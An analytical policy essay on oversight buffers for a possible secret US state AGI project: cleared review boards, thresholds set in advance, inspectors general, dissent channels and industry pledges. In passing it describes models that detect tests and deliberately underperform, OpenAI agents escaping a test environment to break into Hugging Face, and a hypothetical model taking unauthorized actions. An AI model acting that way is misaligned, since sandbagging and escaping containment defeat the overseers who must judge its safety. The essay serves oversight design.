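There is no public evidence that the US government is secretly building its own frontier AI models, but the idea has supporters. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for the government to take over the AI companies. The R Street Institute opposes this in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

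Under Executive Order 14409, officials test models that companies have built. In a state project the government would also be the developer and the main customer, so the people judging whether a model was safe would work for the people who wanted it finished. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea but proposes seven safety features for one:

- reporting rules that bring dangerous capabilities to the leaders' attention, with a protected channel for dissent;
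- thresholds and procedures for pausing work;
- a board of technical experts with power to approve or block important steps;
- internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates risk;
- an office that tracks foreign rivals and plans for crises;
- research on how to verify international agreements;
- limits on how far AI may take over the project's own research.

### The case for a secret state project

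The best argument for secrecy is that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could be stolen. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that keeping weights from a determined foreign state may be impossible without government help.

A state project might also be more cautious than competing firms. In 2024 Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was pulling ahead. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without losing ground to a domestic competitor. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, also argues in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that a developer with no close rivals has room to slow down, and that even pauses of a few months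 could be hugely valuable.

An earlier note, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), is more doubtful. Merging the Western projects would leave China in the race and might make it speed up. Leaders who had set up a project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. The note tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. Fewer people outside the project would have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Any checks built into the project would depend on government policy, which is easier to reverse than competition between companies.

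Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once favoured secrecy because he thought openness would make rivals race harder. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* he says he changed his mind because they are racing anyway. He expects a secret project to leave a few dozen people responsible for making the most powerful models safe and checking that they are. He also expects the White House to hesitate to bring in outside experts, since each might leak. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

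The fear of leaks is reasonable, but the risk from adding reviewers can look larger than it is when few people already know the secrets. Suppose each person who knows them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. Adding 30 reviewers to a project of 3,000 people raises the expected number of leaks by 1 per cent. If only 50 people know what the newest model can do, adding 30 reviewers raises it by 60 per cent. In both cases the reviewers add about a 3 per cent chance of a leak each year, which may be worth accepting to find a serious flaw.

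Kokotajlo proposes keeping the weights secret while publishing what the models can do and why the developer thinks they are safe. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models in internal use. He accepts that hostile governments would learn some things sooner, but thinks China's spies would learn most of them anyway. That is a guess, and it is less likely to be true of terrorists and smaller states, which have fewer spies. His plan would also end the project's secrecy, so a government that insists on secrecy needs other buffers.

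### Why AI models are harder to judge than vaccines

The FDA could hold Pfizer to its criteria because scientists agreed that a randomized trial could measure whether a vaccine worked. No comparable test shows that an AI model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may be able to detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which would hide a dangerous ability.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In the United States, a reactor designer must show that a major meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. To be 95 per cent confident that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one task in 10,000, an AI project would need to run about 30,000 test tasks without a failure. The result would hold only if the model behaved the same way in real use.

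Developers also keep retraining AI models and giving them new tools, whereas a vaccine stays the same from the trial to the clinic. Each change to a model can make old test results unreliable. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes new reports whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grows by a set factor. In 2025 the factor that triggered new tests was 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. If AI systems take over much of the research and speed it up thirtyfold, the project may need at least thirty times as many hours of human review.

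The third difference is that a model can do harm before its release, because developers first use it in their own research. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A secret project might never release its models, so a rule that applied only at release might never take effect.

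Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes checkpoints before and after the main training run, before any internal use, and before each increase in a model's access to data or computers. At each checkpoint the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to continue. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point. A president who had started the project to win a race might not accept a pause.

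These differences also limit what AI overseers can learn from nuclear programmes. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The nuclear cases still show who can see secret evidence and who can object, but they offer little help in deciding what to measure.

### Cleared reviewers instead of public committees

The FDA's advisory committees were a strong buffer because they met in public and recorded each member's vote by name. In a secret project, the nearest substitute is a board of reviewers with security clearances.

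The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have much more power than the FDA's advisers or the nuclear safety board. Congress would authorize it to approve or block the training of larger models and the use of finished models in particular kinds of research. Its members would be civilian experts in AI risk, appointed much as the nuclear board's members are. Riskier decisions would need more than a simple majority. The board would rule only on technical safety and leave strategy to others.

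If an AI project needs the board's approval, an empty board also stops the project, which gives a president in a hurry a reason to fill the seats. When the nuclear safety board lost its quorum, by contrast, it lost most of its power and the weapons plants kept running.

But the president could fill such boards with loyalists. A board that can block a government project probably exercises executive power, so after the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members at will. Giving the board a veto would therefore give the president more reason to dismiss them, and it wouldn't make dismissal any harder.

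Independent members would also be hard to find, because the project would employ many of the people who understand frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from CAISI and from independent research groups such as METR, which tests AI models. The paper cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A board of eminent computer scientists could therefore miss such risks.

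A classified programme could share control with foreign governments, which a president could not dismiss. Forethought's 2026 note describes a hypothetical project with nine founding countries, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes. The US could make most decisions alone, but deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Each would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

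This would be a much stronger check than a domestic board, but it would also expose the secrets to more people and governments. Half of the data centres would still be on US territory, and the US might try to seize them. The note states that its specifics are almost certainly wrong.

### A technical official who reports to Congress

In 2020 Peter Marks threatened to resign publicly, which a scientist in a secret project could not do. Congress could instead require a named technical official to write a personal judgment before each important use of a model, and require the project to send that judgment unaltered to the relevant committees. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories already report this way once a year, but AI models change too quickly for an annual report.

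Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint but not decide what to do about it, so that enthusiasm for the project would be less likely to distort the estimate. However, reports of dangerous capabilities would go only to the board, selected officials in the executive branch and the project's own monitoring teams, not to Congress.

The paper's model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system that US agencies use to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A similar AI warning could easily go to a few congressional leaders as well, though a president might resist this.

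A named official can still fail as a buffer. The president could appoint someone agreeable or leave an acting official in the post. A nervous official could obscure an objection with qualifications, so the law should also require a plain yes or no on whether the model met the threshold. The lawmakers who read the report might support the president, or might lack staff with security clearances who could explain it to them.

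Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by telling one designated colleague. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it stopped, and the board would decide if they could not resolve the concern. Toyota factory workers have a similar power to stop the production line. A project that feared sabotage could let staff request a pause instead. Either rule would protect against a dangerous training run but would not stop leaders from using a model that had already finished training.

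### Thresholds set before the tests

Anyone could compare Pfizer's results with the criteria the FDA had published. A secret project would hide its results and test questions, but it could often publish the threshold. For example, a rule that a model passes only if it takes an unauthorized action in fewer than one in 1,000 test runs reveals very little about how to attack the model.

If even the number is sensitive, the project could lodge it with congressional committees before testing starts. It could also publish a hash of the document containing the number. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and outsiders could not work out a long document from it. If the document became public years later, anyone could use the hash to check that it was the original version.

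Even if the number stays the same, leaders could weaken a threshold by changing what counts as a failure, how hard the testers try to provoke one, or which version of the model they test. The document therefore has to specify those choices too, and any amendment should reach Congress before the next results come in. Hastings-Woodhouse would also set thresholds for reporting a capability well below the level that forces a pause, so that leaders have time to prepare.

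Some changes will be justified, because nobody yet knows which thresholds are right. A project that learns its test is poor should replace it, but from outside this could look like giving in to pressure. If the project wrote down and dated its reasons before the new tests, cleared reviewers could more easily tell the difference, though the public would have to trust those reviewers.

### What AI companies have promised

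The companies that signed the 2020 vaccine pledge needed the public to trust their products. In a secret project, the government is the only customer and may also direct the work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept national defence contracts, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act could support a full takeover of AI development.

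At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised internal controls on their models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The commitment includes most of the likely American suppliers, a strength it shares with the vaccine pledge. But the government would have to hold the companies to it while also being the customer demanding the model.

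The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. It commits developers to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

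*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Call sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it is too weak. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signing-day list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI, without explanation.

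The Paris Call would do little to restrain a secret American project. Its promise to protect whistleblowers does not bind the US government. Developers agreed to shut down only operations "within their control", which might not include a model they had handed over to the state. They also promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but in a state project those authorities would be part of the government that wanted the model.

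The closest a company can come to a public promise is a condition in its contract, such as a ban on using a model before it passes certain tests. Unlike a pledge, a contract can be enforceable. But as with the vaccine pledge, the conditions would be weak unless every capable supplier insisted on the same ones. The companies could also file the conditions with Congress.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

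In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October they published a letter they had sent to the company's leaders about the dismissals, and OpenAI replied the next day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

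The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They fear the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly. OpenAI told reporters the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported, but gave no further details.

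The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers could have broken a rule while trying to make the company safer, and the company could have enforced the rule more strictly because it disliked what they were doing. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches to judge.

A similar dispute in a classified project would be far more dangerous for the staff, because sharing the wrong document could be a crime and the researchers could not defend themselves in a public letter. The project would need a written list of whom staff may speak to outside the chain of command and what they may show them. Otherwise, managers could later decide that a conversation with a reviewer was a leak.

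Warnings that stay inside an organisation are easier to ignore. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. In company emails, executives called for faster testing.

### Inspectors general and protected disclosure

In 2020, reporters revealed that the White House was holding up the FDA's vaccine criteria. Someone who leaked similar news from a classified project could go to prison. The nearest lawful substitute for press exposure is an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within and can demand documents and receive complaints from whistleblowers.

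Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The paper also proposes a dissent channel for employees, based on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would examine each objection and try to resolve it. Employees could stay anonymous by having a surrogate present their case, and they could appeal.

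Legal protection for whistleblowers has gaps. No court has tested whether whistleblower laws cover government dissent channels. The rule for contractors protects people who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Such a danger is hard to prove when a model has not yet harmed anyone and experts disagree about how likely it is to do so. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

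An inspector general may also be too slow. The defence department's inspector general reports to Congress every six months, but leaders could deploy a model within weeks, so only an urgent report outside the normal cycle would arrive in time. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Kokotajlo warns that a president who already supports the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor and could help discredit the accusation.

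In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises overseers $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over a year. It also plans to test tools that show reviewers the inputs and outputs of an AI-assisted government decision and which other programs the model used. The overseers would keep control of the evidence.

Such records could help an inspector find out who changed a test or ignored a warning. But the offer covers how agencies use AI and gives nobody a say in whether a model is fit for use. The money equals half of CAISI's annual budget, and some of it comes as credits for products made by OpenAI, which overseers may need to investigate. OpenAI also states that it does not oversee the government "nor should it". That is a sound view of democracy, but it means OpenAI is not offering to act as a buffer.

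### A worked example: a model that misses its threshold

Suppose a secret project has built a model that finds and repairs flaws in computer networks. Under the published threshold, the model can be used on military networks only if it takes an unauthorized action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs. In 10,000 runs it does so 30 times, or 3 per 1,000. The margin of error is about 2 to 4.3 per 1,000, so bad luck does not explain the result. The White House believes a rival state is about to attack and wants the model in use within three weeks.

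An aide then suggests counting only serious unauthorized actions. Eight of the 30 qualify, a rate of 0.8 per 1,000, so the model passes. It would still fail a rule like the FDA's, which accounted for the margin of error, because with only eight cases the true rate could be as high as 1.6 per 1,000.

The table shows what might happen next. It assumes a five-member board that needs four votes to approve a risky use.

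| Day | Without the substitutes | With the substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The testers tell the head of the project, who tells the White House | The technical official, the board, the inspector general and two congressional committees also get the result |
| 3 | The head of the project accepts the new way of counting | The new rule cannot apply to tests that are already finished, and Congress sees the request |
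| 5 | A tester who objects can complain to a manager, resign quietly or leak illegally | A panel outside the tester's chain of command hears the objection |
| 10 | Nobody has to put a judgment in writing | The official writes that the model missed the threshold |
| 14 | The White House decides | The board votes, and any two members can block the model |
| 21 | The model is running on military networks, and the public still believes that the threshold applies | The model stays off the networks unless the law lets the president override the board |

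Telling Congress may not be enough without the board's vote. Exposure to a few lawmakers who cannot speak publicly harms a president less than a newspaper story does. In the inequality from the start, suppose the leader gains 10 from deployment and loses 4 by overruling people. If the committees are certain to find out but can inflict a loss of only 5, the total loss of 9 is still less than the gain, so the leader deploys the model.

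Leaders could also try to get around the substitutes. They might call the deployment a field trial, so the threshold has to cover any connection to a military network, whatever it is called. They might dismiss the official on day 9, so the law should entitle a departing official to send a final judgment to Congress. They might exaggerate the threat from rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The paper therefore proposes keeping the office that tracks rivals separate from the teams that build the models.

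But the threat might be real, and waiting might do more harm than the model would. If the model made 2,000 repairs a week and behaved as it did in the tests, it would take about six unauthorized actions a week, one or two of them serious. A successful attack on the same networks could be much worse.

The board could allow a limited exception, as Brazil's regulator did with Sputnik V. It might approve the model on a few networks for 30 days and require a person to confirm each action. The threshold would stay in force, and Congress would know about the exception. But these limits are less reliable for an AI model than for a vaccine. A state that imports 1,000 doses can harm at most about 1,000 people, whereas a model with access to one network may be able to break into others.
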